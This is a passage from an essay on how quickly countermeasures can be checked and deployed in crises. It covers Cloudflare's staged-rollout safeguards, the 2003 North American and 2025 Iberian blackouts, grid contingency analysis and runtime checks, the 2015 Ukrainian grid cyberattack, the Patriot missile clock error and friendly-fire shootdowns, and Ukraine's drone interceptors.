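After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to release settings in stages, but it had not finished the work when the December outage happened. By May 2026, it had built Snapstone, a system that releases settings in stages, monitors errors and rolls back automatically. If a server receives settings it cannot read, it keeps the old ones where possible. To shorten the wait between an alert and a rollback, Cloudflare created emergency access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April. AI systems also compare new code with written rules, and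 a person reviews anything they flag.

Building these safeguards also caused an outage. In February 2026, as part of the same programme, Cloudflare was replacing a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses with an automated one, and the new automation failed, according to Cloudflare (2026).

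## Power grid collapses in 2003 and 2025

Cloudflare could end its outage within a minute of reversing a setting because its servers were still running. A collapsed power grid cannot be restored as quickly, because its operators have to restart power stations, many of which need electricity to start, and reconnect the network piece by piece. Restoring power took up to 16 hours in Spain in April 2025 and two days in parts of the United States in August 2003. The attack window therefore closes when the grid collapses.

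Operators also cannot try a countermeasure on 1 per cent of the grid first. The large generators in a connected region turn in step, and closing a single line changes the flow of power on many others at once. Operators therefore check their plans mainly by simulation.

### An hour of warning in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 developed over about an hour before spreading rapidly. At 15:05, a major power line belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into a tree and disconnected. Two more followed at 15:32 and 15:41. Each failure pushed power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail. At about 16:06, another major line disconnected and the failures spread out of control. Within seven minutes, the blackout spread from the Akron area across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on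 Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand.

Load shedding, or deliberately cutting off some customers so that the remaining lines can cope, would have prevented the 2003 blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the amount that operators needed to cut in the Cleveland and Akron area, before the last major line failed, at about 1,500 MW. That is 2.4 per cent of the demand in the area that later lost power. By Beattie's rule, if customers would be without power equally long either way, cutting 1,500 MW makes sense once the chance of a blackout on that scale exceeds 2.4 per cent. The real threshold was lower, because operators can reconnect 1,500 MW much faster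 than they can restart a collapsed grid.

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to order the cut, but they didn't know they needed it. The company's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14 and nobody noticed, so the control room received no warning when the lines failed. The operators could have drafted the countermeasure in minutes and had time to check it, but the hour passed before they detected the problem.

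### Half an hour of oscillations in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also had a slow phase. The operators noticed the trouble and responded, but their actions made a different problem, with the grid's voltage, worse.

In an alternating-current network, some energy moves back and forth without doing useful work. Coils store this energy in magnetic fields, and capacitors store it in electric fields. Engineers call the exchange reactive power. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to balance it locally.

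A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts absorption to a quarter. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a busy line therefore lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded one raises it. Operators can counter high voltage by connecting reactors, which are large coils that absorb the surplus reactive power.

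Shortly after noon on 28 April, the grid began to oscillate. Bialek compares the generators to weights joined by elastic strings, so that disturbing one makes the others start to bounce. The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 swings a second, and investigators later traced it to the controls of a renewable power plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower and of a well-known type, in which the generators of Spain and Portugal swing against those of eastern Europe.

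Operators in Spain and France took several measures against the oscillations:

| Measure | Intended effect | Effect on voltage in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten power lines | Strengthen the network | Higher, because the other lines carried less current |
| Reduce exports to France | Reduce the strain on weak connections | Higher, because less power crossed Spain |
| Disconnect some reactors | Raise the voltage, which had dipped, and improve damping | Higher |
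| Send a fixed amount of power over the direct-current link to France | Damp the oscillations | No direct effect |

The measures damped the oscillations. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, states that the measures on the connection with France follow a procedure agreed with its French counterpart, and that the fixed-power setting had damped oscillations well for years. The response had been verified in advance, but *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that these pre-defined actions made the high voltage worse.

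The procedure's record showed that it could damp oscillations, but not how much voltage margin remained on a day when only ten conventional power stations were regulating voltage. That was fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, and another station that Red Eléctrica had told to connect wasn't ready in time. The first oscillation was also only similar to the kind the measures were meant for. Bialek warns that the usual remedies may not damp oscillations caused by a plant's control software, because the mechanism is completely different.

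At 12:32, control-room displays would not have shown an obvious emergency. The oscillations had ended, and the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below both the 420 kV upper limit used in most of Europe and Spain's higher limit of 435 kV.

### The last minute and a half

A large group of renewable plants then reduced output, and the grid collapsed 84 seconds after the minute began. The times below come from Bialek and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026.

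| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units lose 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
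| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects; the blackout is complete |

Each loss raised the voltage and so helped cause the next. Renewable plants in Spain had to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was, so a plant that produced less also absorbed less. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the initial fall of 500 MW removed about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption. Another 165 MVAr was lost when the Granada transformer disconnected, because the plants behind it had been absorbing that amount. The rising voltage then disconnected more plants. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the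 third about a second later.

Spain had plenty of equipment that could have absorbed the surplus. About 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Albustami and Taha put the capacity out of service at 2,700 MVAr, more than 16 times what the Granada plants had been absorbing. But staff had to choose which reactors to connect and switch them by hand, and the panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

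In Spain, the operators lacked time to deploy a defence. Connecting a reactor is a standard remedy for high voltage and needs hardly any checking, but they could not have connected one in time even if checking had been instant.

The time people had to act differed less between 2003 and 2025 than the speeds of the two cascades suggest. Both events had a slow phase, about an hour in Ohio and half an hour in Spain, in which people could have prevented the collapse. Anything that needed a human decision had to happen then. In Ohio, the danger came from the lines failing during the slow phase, which a working alarm would have shown. In Spain, the visible problem had ended before the dangerous one appeared, so operators would have needed a check that could find a risk while every reading was normal.

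### How a control room checks a switching plan

A switching plan lists the lines and equipment that operators intend to connect or disconnect. Testing one starts with state estimation, in which a program looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the sensor readings and obey the laws of electricity. This step is needed because sensors fail and readings arrive at slightly different times, so the control room doesn't have a complete and consistent picture of the grid. If one meter reports 300 MW entering a line and another reports 100 MW leaving it, the program can detect that one of them is probably wrong.

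The next step is contingency analysis. The program applies the plan to the estimated state, removes one component, and calculates where the power would go. It repeats this for every important line, transformer and generator. The plan passes if no single loss would overload another component or push a voltage outside its limits.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW into a city, 300 MW each, and each can safely carry 500 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is within the limit. If an operator took one out of service for repairs, the other two would also carry 450 MW each, and nothing on the screen would look wrong. But if one of those two then failed, the last line would have to carry all 900 MW, so the program rejects the plan.

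Contingency analysis calculates only where the grid would settle after the loss. A dynamic simulation calculates the behaviour of generators, control systems and protective devices on the way there, in steps of a few thousandths of a second. It can show that oscillations would break up the grid before it reached a state that looks safe. It also takes far more computing, since every event needs its own simulation.

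State estimation and contingency analysis typically run every few minutes. Control rooms that run dynamic simulations continuously often need 5 to 15 minutes per cycle. NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, requires operators to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers current conditions and the effects of likely failures.

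At that minimum rate, a control room would have completed two assessments during the hour of line failures in Ohio. In Spain, it would have completed one between the first oscillation and the blackout, and almost certainly none in the last 84 seconds. A five-minute cycle would have allowed two assessments between the end of the second oscillation and the start of the voltage rise. Existing methods were therefore fast enough to assess the grid as the operators had left it at 12:22, provided the assessments covered the right things.

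A check also has to be running when operators need it. In 2003, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region, had a state estimator that ran every five minutes. Shortly after noon on the day of the blackout, it gave a poor result because its model had the wrong status for a line that had gone out of service. An engineer turned off the automatic schedule to fix the problem and forgot to turn it back on. After colleagues noticed, they also had to correct the status of another line. MISO had the estimator and the contingency analysis working properly again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

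Even a working check covers only a limited list of events. A grid with 2,000 important components has 2,000 possible single losses but 1,999,000 possible pairs. If one calculation takes a hundredth of a second, one computer checks the single losses in 20 seconds and the pairs in about five and a half hours. There are far too many longer sequences, like the one in Spain, to test them all. Engineers can simulate a cascade only if they know which events to start with and how the devices on the grid will react.

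### Relays and load shedding act without a new check

A short circuit can destroy equipment within seconds, so grids rely on relays, devices that disconnect a component when a local measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers choose each threshold and delay beforehand, after simulating many possible faults. Albustami and Taha's simulations use a typical setting, in which a plant disconnects after one second at 1.10 times its normal voltage, or after 0.16 seconds at 1.20 times. Nobody could run a new simulation in that time, and waiting for one could destroy the equipment.

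Engineers prepare automatic load shedding in the same way. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, 50 cycles a second in Europe. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers in stages. Albustami and Taha's model sheds 7.5 per cent of demand at each of six frequencies between 49.0 and 48.0 cycles a second. Engineers can study the size and order of these blocks for months, and a relay then needs only a frequency reading to disconnect one.

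In Spain and Portugal, load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It was meant for a shortage of generation, the usual cause of falling frequency. This time the frequency was falling because high voltage was disconnecting generators. Cutting off customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further. Bialek reports that the investigators found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout either.

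A smaller collapse in the Czech Republic ten weeks later shows that load shedding can also fail against a shortage of generation, the problem it is designed to address. An overloaded line disconnected, and soon afterwards part of the country was cut off from the rest of the grid. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), generation in that area fell so far short of demand that automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling.

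Relays can also spread a failure. The uncontrolled cascade in 2003 started when a line was carrying too much current at low voltage and a relay disconnected it as if it had a short circuit. In Spain, the investigators found that many plants had overvoltage settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

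Such settings protect the owner's plant and may look cautious when an engineer checks that plant alone. The danger comes from many plants disconnecting one after another. Checking for that risk requires a model of the whole grid with each plant's actual settings, and the result is valid only while those settings stay the same. The panel recommended that grid operators verify the settings and investigate unexpected disconnections that happen on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little harm.

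### Simulating an overvoltage cascade

Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the Spanish cascade on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes. The grid survived in its ordinary state. Some plants disconnected in the harder variants, but the region never separated from the rest of the grid in 57 simulations. They then made the grid more like Spain's, with more renewable generation, fewer conventional generators, a surplus of reactive power and weaker connections to its neighbours. An output reduction like the one on 28 April then caused a collapse.

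They changed one condition at a time to see what the collapse depended on:

| Condition changed | First large plant disconnects after | Region separates after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Plants do not reduce their output | never | never |
| Renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage | never | never |
| Plant relays wait 0.05 seconds before disconnecting | 14.2 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
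| The most exposed plant starts with three times the voltage margin | 42.2 seconds | 59.4 seconds |

"Never" means not within the 100 seconds simulated. In the unchanged case, only four seconds passed between the first disconnection and the separation. Letting renewable plants respond to the voltage, as Portugal already required of plants above 1 MW, kept all the large plants connected. The larger margin would have given staff about 40 seconds before the separation, which is still very little time to switch reactors by hand.

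These results come from a grid that Albustami and Taha adjusted until it resembled Spain's in important respects, so they show how such a cascade can work, but not how likely one is. The voltage also rose more slowly than in Spain, and the plants disconnected in a different order. Still, the comparison supports the panel's view that how renewable plants were operated mattered a great deal. The plants had the necessary equipment, and the Spanish operator had been waiting for regulators to approve new requirements.

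### Faster checks

A simulation is faster than real time if it can predict the next 20 seconds in less than 20 seconds. Choosing a countermeasure during a cascade would require at least this speed, but this speed alone would not be enough. A program running at four times real time would take five seconds to predict the next 20. Testing ten possible responses one after another would take 50 seconds, more than twice the 22 seconds between the first large disconnection in Spain and the loss of synchronism. Ten computers working in parallel could finish in five seconds, but only automatic equipment could detect the problem, send the command and let it take effect in the remaining 17.

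Another approach is to run fewer full simulations. Albustami and Taha designed a method that starts from the latest estimate of the grid's state and treats the grid's response to a small disturbance as roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance. For each possible event, the method estimates how the voltage at every overvoltage relay would change over the next second or two, predicts which relays would disconnect their plants, and adds the effect of those disconnections. Engineers can then fully simulate only the most dangerous events.

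To test this, they applied 53 events to several versions of their artificial grid, all based on its ordinary state, and compared the predictions with 318 full simulations. In 77 of the simulations, the event made at least one further plant disconnect. The method flagged all 77, along with four events that were harmless. No plant it classed as safe disconnected within the period examined. Its estimate of when the first further plant would disconnect was at most 0.004 seconds late and at most 0.30 seconds early.

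A screening tool should err in this direction, because a false alarm leads to an extra simulation, while a missed cascade can leave a country without power. But the approximation was compared with a slower simulation of the same artificial grid, so the results don't show how well either method would predict the behaviour of a real one. The approximation also becomes less reliable after many plants have disconnected, which makes it more useful for preventing a cascade than for controlling one that has started.

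A third way to save time is to train a neural network on thousands of completed simulations, then use it to estimate the outcome of a new event in a single quick calculation. The network can be badly wrong about a state unlike any in its training data. A formal check can reduce this risk by proving a limit on the network's output for every state within a specified range. That proof would cover only the network, so if the simulations left out the overvoltage relays, the network could reproduce their results perfectly and still fail to predict the Spanish cascade.

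### Checking a control action in milliseconds

A runtime check tests a single action just before equipment carries it out. Engineers work out beforehand which combinations of voltage, current and frequency are safe, so during operation a program only has to calculate whether the action would keep the grid within that safe range.

In an invented example, the voltage at a plant is 1.085 times normal, and its relay disconnects the plant at 1.10. Each extra 100 MVAr in the area raises the voltage by 0.01. If an operator or an AI system tries to reconnect a line that would add 80 MVAr, the expected voltage is 1.093, so the program allows it. A second such line would bring the voltage to 1.101, so the program blocks it. Each check takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, and a computer can do this for thousands of relays in far less than a millisecond.

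Obtaining the numbers is the difficult part. The figure of 0.01 per 100 MVAr depends on which lines and generators are connected, so it can change after every switching operation. Someone also has to know the relay's location and settings. A runtime check is fast because most of the analysis has already been done using state estimation and a model.

When an event threatens to disconnect further plants, a more elaborate version of Albustami and Taha's method calculates the smallest fast adjustment of reactive power that would keep the voltage at every relay below its threshold. If none exists, it reports how far the available equipment falls short. They tested this version on four standard grids, ranging from a small two-area textbook network to a 2,224-node model of Great Britain. Whenever the method found that a fast adjustment would be enough, full simulations confirmed that it prevented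 the disconnections during the period examined. The model of Great Britain is less realistic than its size suggests, because it represents generators very simply.

They also suggest preparing the adjustment before the event. After each state estimate, the program would work out a response to every dangerous event on its list and send it to automatic equipment, which would carry it out if the event occurred. For instance, if a certain plant disconnected, nearby equipment would immediately absorb a set amount of reactive power. The response would be verified in advance for the state of the grid a few minutes ago, rather than for conditions that engineers imagined years earlier. In Spain, once the operators had dealt with the oscillations, such a system could have prepared for the loss of the Granada transformer. It would have needed accurate data about the plants, and reactors or other devices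 that respond without a person.

### A fast answer from a wrong model

Some of those data did not exist. The panel asked the owners of plants that had disconnected before the blackout for their fault recordings, which would show what each relay had measured. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as reporting that owners said they had no such recordings, and that it therefore could not establish why some plants disconnected. Clocks at different sites also showed different times, and operators could not fully observe the parts of the network where some plants were located. Investigators could not determine the exact order of events in almost 11 months, so a control room could hardly have done so in 84 seconds.

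Conventional power stations also behaved unexpectedly. Spanish rules required them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, and some did not. The rules set no response time and imposed no penalty for falling short. According to Albustami and Taha, the operator assessed this service only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour. A simulation that assumed every station followed the rules would have overestimated the grid's absorption of reactive power.

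Operators also could not see or control most rooftop solar units below 1 MW, but data from two manufacturers showed that panels disconnected as the voltage on the main network rose. This appeared on the operators' instruments as rising demand, because houses that had been using their own solar power began drawing from the grid.

The voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models, which calculate where the grid settles, reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this rise. Running those models faster would not have corrected the error.

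Even a contingency analysis that predicted the exact size of the voltage rise would not have flagged the Granada transformer, because the usual check looked at the transformer's 400 kV side. The voltage there was 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, well within the Spanish limit of 435 kV. But the relay measured the other side, where the voltage was higher relative to its normal value of 220 kV. It was set to disconnect at 1.10 times normal, or 242 kV, so it could disconnect the transformer while the voltage was still below that network's upper limit of 245 kV.

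Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents also did not count the overvoltage behind the 2025 blackout as a violation. According to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times normal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not violate any criterion either.

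The objection that speed is useless when the model is wrong is largely right about Spain, where better data would have helped more than a faster computer. But a check can allow for uncertainty. Albustami and Taha's program uses upper and lower bounds for uncertain settings, and lists a plant as unresolved if it lacks the data to show that the plant is safe. An operator who had seen a long list of unresolved plants at 12:25 might have reconnected some reactors as a mild, temporary precaution, though this could have lowered the voltage too far if the oscillations had returned.

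A faster simulation also makes it easier to try different assumptions. An engineer who doesn't know whether the relays in an area are set to 1.08 or 1.10 can test both, and many values in between. This only helps with uncertainties the engineer already knows about, so it would not have revealed the behaviour of rooftop panels to someone who had left them out of the model.

### A deliberate attack on the grid

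Investigators found no sign of sabotage in the 2003 blackout, but attackers have deliberately cut power in other cases. On 23 December 2015, intruders broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attacks on the three companies began within about half an hour of each other, and at one company the intruders disconnected around 30 substations.

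The defenders had much longer after the first detectable sign than the operators in Ohio or Spain did. The intruders had sent employees infected e-mail attachments and had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months, collecting passwords and learning how the control systems worked. If somebody had noticed, there would have been far more than enough time for any network defence that would have fitted into the weekend of the Hugging Face intrusion.

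Once the first breaker opened, staff had very little time to respond, and the intruders had taken steps to reduce it further. Unlike a random fault, the attack disabled the tools needed for repair. The intruders damaged the devices that passed commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely, and flooded a telephone line with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

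Deliberate attacks are also harder for control rooms to check for. Contingency analysis tests whether the grid can survive the loss of any one component, because independent faults rarely happen together. But an intruder can open 30 breakers in a few minutes and choose the ones that do the most damage. An attacker who understood the situation in Spain at 12:32 might have needed to disconnect only one or two plants.

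A runtime check could help against commands like those in Ukraine. Each was a valid instruction to open a breaker, but a program could calculate within milliseconds that the command would cut off thousands of customers, and hold it until a second person approved it. The program would have to run where intruders could not switch it off, and it would need an exception for load shedding, which deliberately cuts off customers and cannot wait for approval.

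The Ukrainian companies restored power within about six hours by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They could do this because the rest of the country's grid was still running.

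## Missile and drone defence

Crews defending against a missile have even less time than the grid operators in Spain. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US officer in Saudi Arabia watched on a monitor as an Iraqi Scud missile came within about 20 miles of Dhahran air base. He could see that the defending battery's radar wasn't tracking it, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). A Scud covers 20 miles in less than 20 seconds. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

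Nobody can write and check a new defence in 20 seconds, so a crew can use only what engineers have already prepared. But an enemy usually fires similar weapons for weeks or months, so engineers have much longer to prepare a defence against them, until the enemy changes its methods. Two weeks before the Scud attack, the US Army had learned of the fault that probably let the missile through.

### The clock error at Dhahran

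The battery used Patriot, a system designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next looks, and processes only the signals from that area, called the range gate. If the computer gets the time wrong, it puts the range gate in the wrong place.

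Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that cutting off the extra digits made every time too short by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. After 100 hours, the error was

*360,000 seconds ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds*

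| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (the radar begins to lose the target) |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The error should have been harmless, because the computer needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are a third of a second short, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. Skeel found that a wartime improvement had stopped the errors from cancelling out. Engineers had written a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but they inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full error remained.

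This change would have passed a short test, because the shift after an hour was only seven metres. The Army did not run an endurance test until after the war.

### Five days to fix, ten days to ship

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20 per cent after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
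| 21 | The office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the range gate, and says that new software is coming |
| 25 | The Scud strikes; the battery has been running for more than 100 hours |
| 26 | The corrected software arrives in Dhahran |

Engineers took five days to confirm the fault, write the correction and release it. GAO does not separate the time spent on diagnosis, drafting and testing, so five days is an upper limit for verification. Shipping took twice as long, which Army officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging transport in a war. The Seattle Times, citing Army documents, reports that a tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so some of the delay may have occurred inside the country. Each battery also had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install a new version.

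The first set of changes to Patriot software for use against ballistic missiles took about 13 months to complete and validate in peacetime (Sherman, 2003, *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*). After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army ordered an emergency release of a newer version and ran the final tests in parallel.

Saving two days at any stage would have brought the software to Dhahran before the attack. Faster testing might have saved those two days, but there was much more time to save in shipping.

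The Army could also have noticed the fault sooner. Iraq had begun firing Scuds on 18 January, more than three weeks before the Israeli data arrived. Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Israeli commanders used portable ones, but US commanders refused to attach them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down.

### The restart that nobody ordered

Restarting the computer was a good temporary measure that was available throughout. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent and put a battery out of action for only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The six batteries protecting the airfields and ports around Dhahran could have restarted in turn, though one battery may not have been able to cover another's area completely.

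Restarting the system regularly was a measure that needed hardly any checking. The shift in Patriot's range gate grows in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours becomes 50 per cent after 20 hours, when Patriot loses a Scud. Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that no crew would run the system for that long, and their warning of 21 February did not say how many hours were too many. The warning could have included an instruction to restart every eight hours.

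Even with the clock error corrected, the battery might have missed. Army investigators called the error the most likely explanation but said they would never know for certain. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. Sherman cites success rates as high as 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel, but these figures are disputed.

### How soon drone defences go out of date

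The war in Ukraine shows the same race over several years, but reliable timings are scarce. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the drone analyst Samuel Bendett, who puts the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko says it typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Phachulia (2026) writes more generally in *Innovation Under Fire* that Ukraine has compressed years of development into weeks or even days. These are well-informed observers' impressions rather than measurements, and they probably cover very different kinds of change, from a new radio setting to a new aircraft.

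*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, draws on public sources and interviews in Ukraine and NATO countries. It divides four years of aerial drone development into eight phases, averaging six months each. One of the changes came in 2024. Russia and Ukraine had been competing to jam the radio links that control drones and to get round each other's jamming. Then drones appeared that received their commands through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so defenders had to rely more on physically destroying drones.

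Interceptor drones, which chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it, have the clearest timeline. In April 2024, the Ukrainian state technology cluster Brave1 opened a competition for models that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). By May 2026, interceptor drones were destroying more than 3,500 drones a month, according to Ukrainian figures in *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that the share of propeller-driven attack drones that Ukraine stopped peaked at around 95 per cent.

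Russia then switched to jet engines. The older attack drones flew at less than 200 km/h, and the new ones fly at 240 to 500 km/h, according to Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*. But Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, says the new drones fly at more than 800 km/h. He estimates that interceptors must reach at least 450 km/h to catch them when they turn or slow down to save fuel.

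| Time in 2026 | Jet-powered drones over Ukraine |
|---|---|
| June | Russia launches about 450 (350 by another count) |
| Early July | Ukraine tests faster interceptors; several become hard to control, some above 400 km/h, and others crash |
| August | Russia launches about 2,850 |
| 3 November | Ukraine stops 56 of 74 in twelve and a half hours (76 per cent) |
| 22 to 28 November | Ukraine stops 871 of 1,126 (77 per cent), compared with 91 per cent of other types |

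The November figures come from Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week*. Ukraine took about two years to get from the competition to the peak in May, though interceptors were in combat well before then and Ukraine spent much of that time expanding production and training crews. Russia began to get around the interceptors within about a month of the peak. About four months after the failed test, Ukraine was stopping three quarters of the jet drones.

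Those four months are not the development time of any one countermeasure. Ukraine has not disclosed how it improved, and aircraft and missiles also shoot down jet drones. All the interception rates come from Ukraine's forces, which have an interest in reporting success. Neither November report gives a rate for August. The older interceptors remain useful because Russia still launches slower drones.

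### Testing in combat

Armies at war accept trials in combat partly because enemy attacks provide many test cases, whereas a drug trial can run out of patients. In the last week of November, Russia launched an average of 161 jet drones a day at Ukraine. Suppose that an old interceptor succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts and a new one in 60 per cent. A comparison with 100 attempts for each would have about a four in five chance of showing a clear difference. If crews could try an interceptor on only one jet drone in five, they would still collect those 200 attempts in about a week.

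Errors also do little harm when a new defence supplements the old ones. If an interceptor misses, the drone flies on as it would have done anyway, and a gun crew further along may still hit it. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, so under Beattie's rule even a small chance of saving a building justifies the attempt. Units can also try a new model in one place first, as in a staged rollout. Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line units often came up with new tactics faster than official procurement could respond.

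The argument is weaker when a change replaces something that works. A faulty software version can disable a battery that was shooting missiles down, and the incomplete clock correction in Patriot did harm. Crews also learn from combat only if somebody records the results. During the Gulf War, the Army adapted Patriot after seeing that Scuds broke up as they fell and filled the radar screen with false targets, but it needed recorded data to notice the drift in the clock.

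### When the target is a friend

Combat is a very bad way to find out whether a defence fires on friendly or civilian aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's investigation report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), says the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules when they did.

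The Patriot battery's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado met all of them as it descended to land. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft also did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. A second identification method might have helped, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's computer. If the battery's crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

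The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted three such incidents in the war. In two of them, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In the third, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first.

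Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Testing the defence only against enemy missiles would therefore have revealed almost no problems. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

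Two aircraft in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000. At that rate, by the calculation used for software updates, a trial would need about 60,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one such error. That is more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign, and the error would kill people. Engineers can test a new classification rule much better by running it on recorded flights without connecting it to a launcher. They can also look for warnings in training. The electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

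Armies can also restrict where a defence may fire, which works like a runtime check on a power grid. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) reports that machine-gun crews around Kyiv may fire only within designated sectors, to protect civilians and friendly aircraft. One gunner says he has about five seconds to engage a drone. That is too little time to work out what lies behind the drone, so someone has to draw the sectors beforehand, and some drones will pass outside them.

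## Vaccine and drug trials during COVID-19

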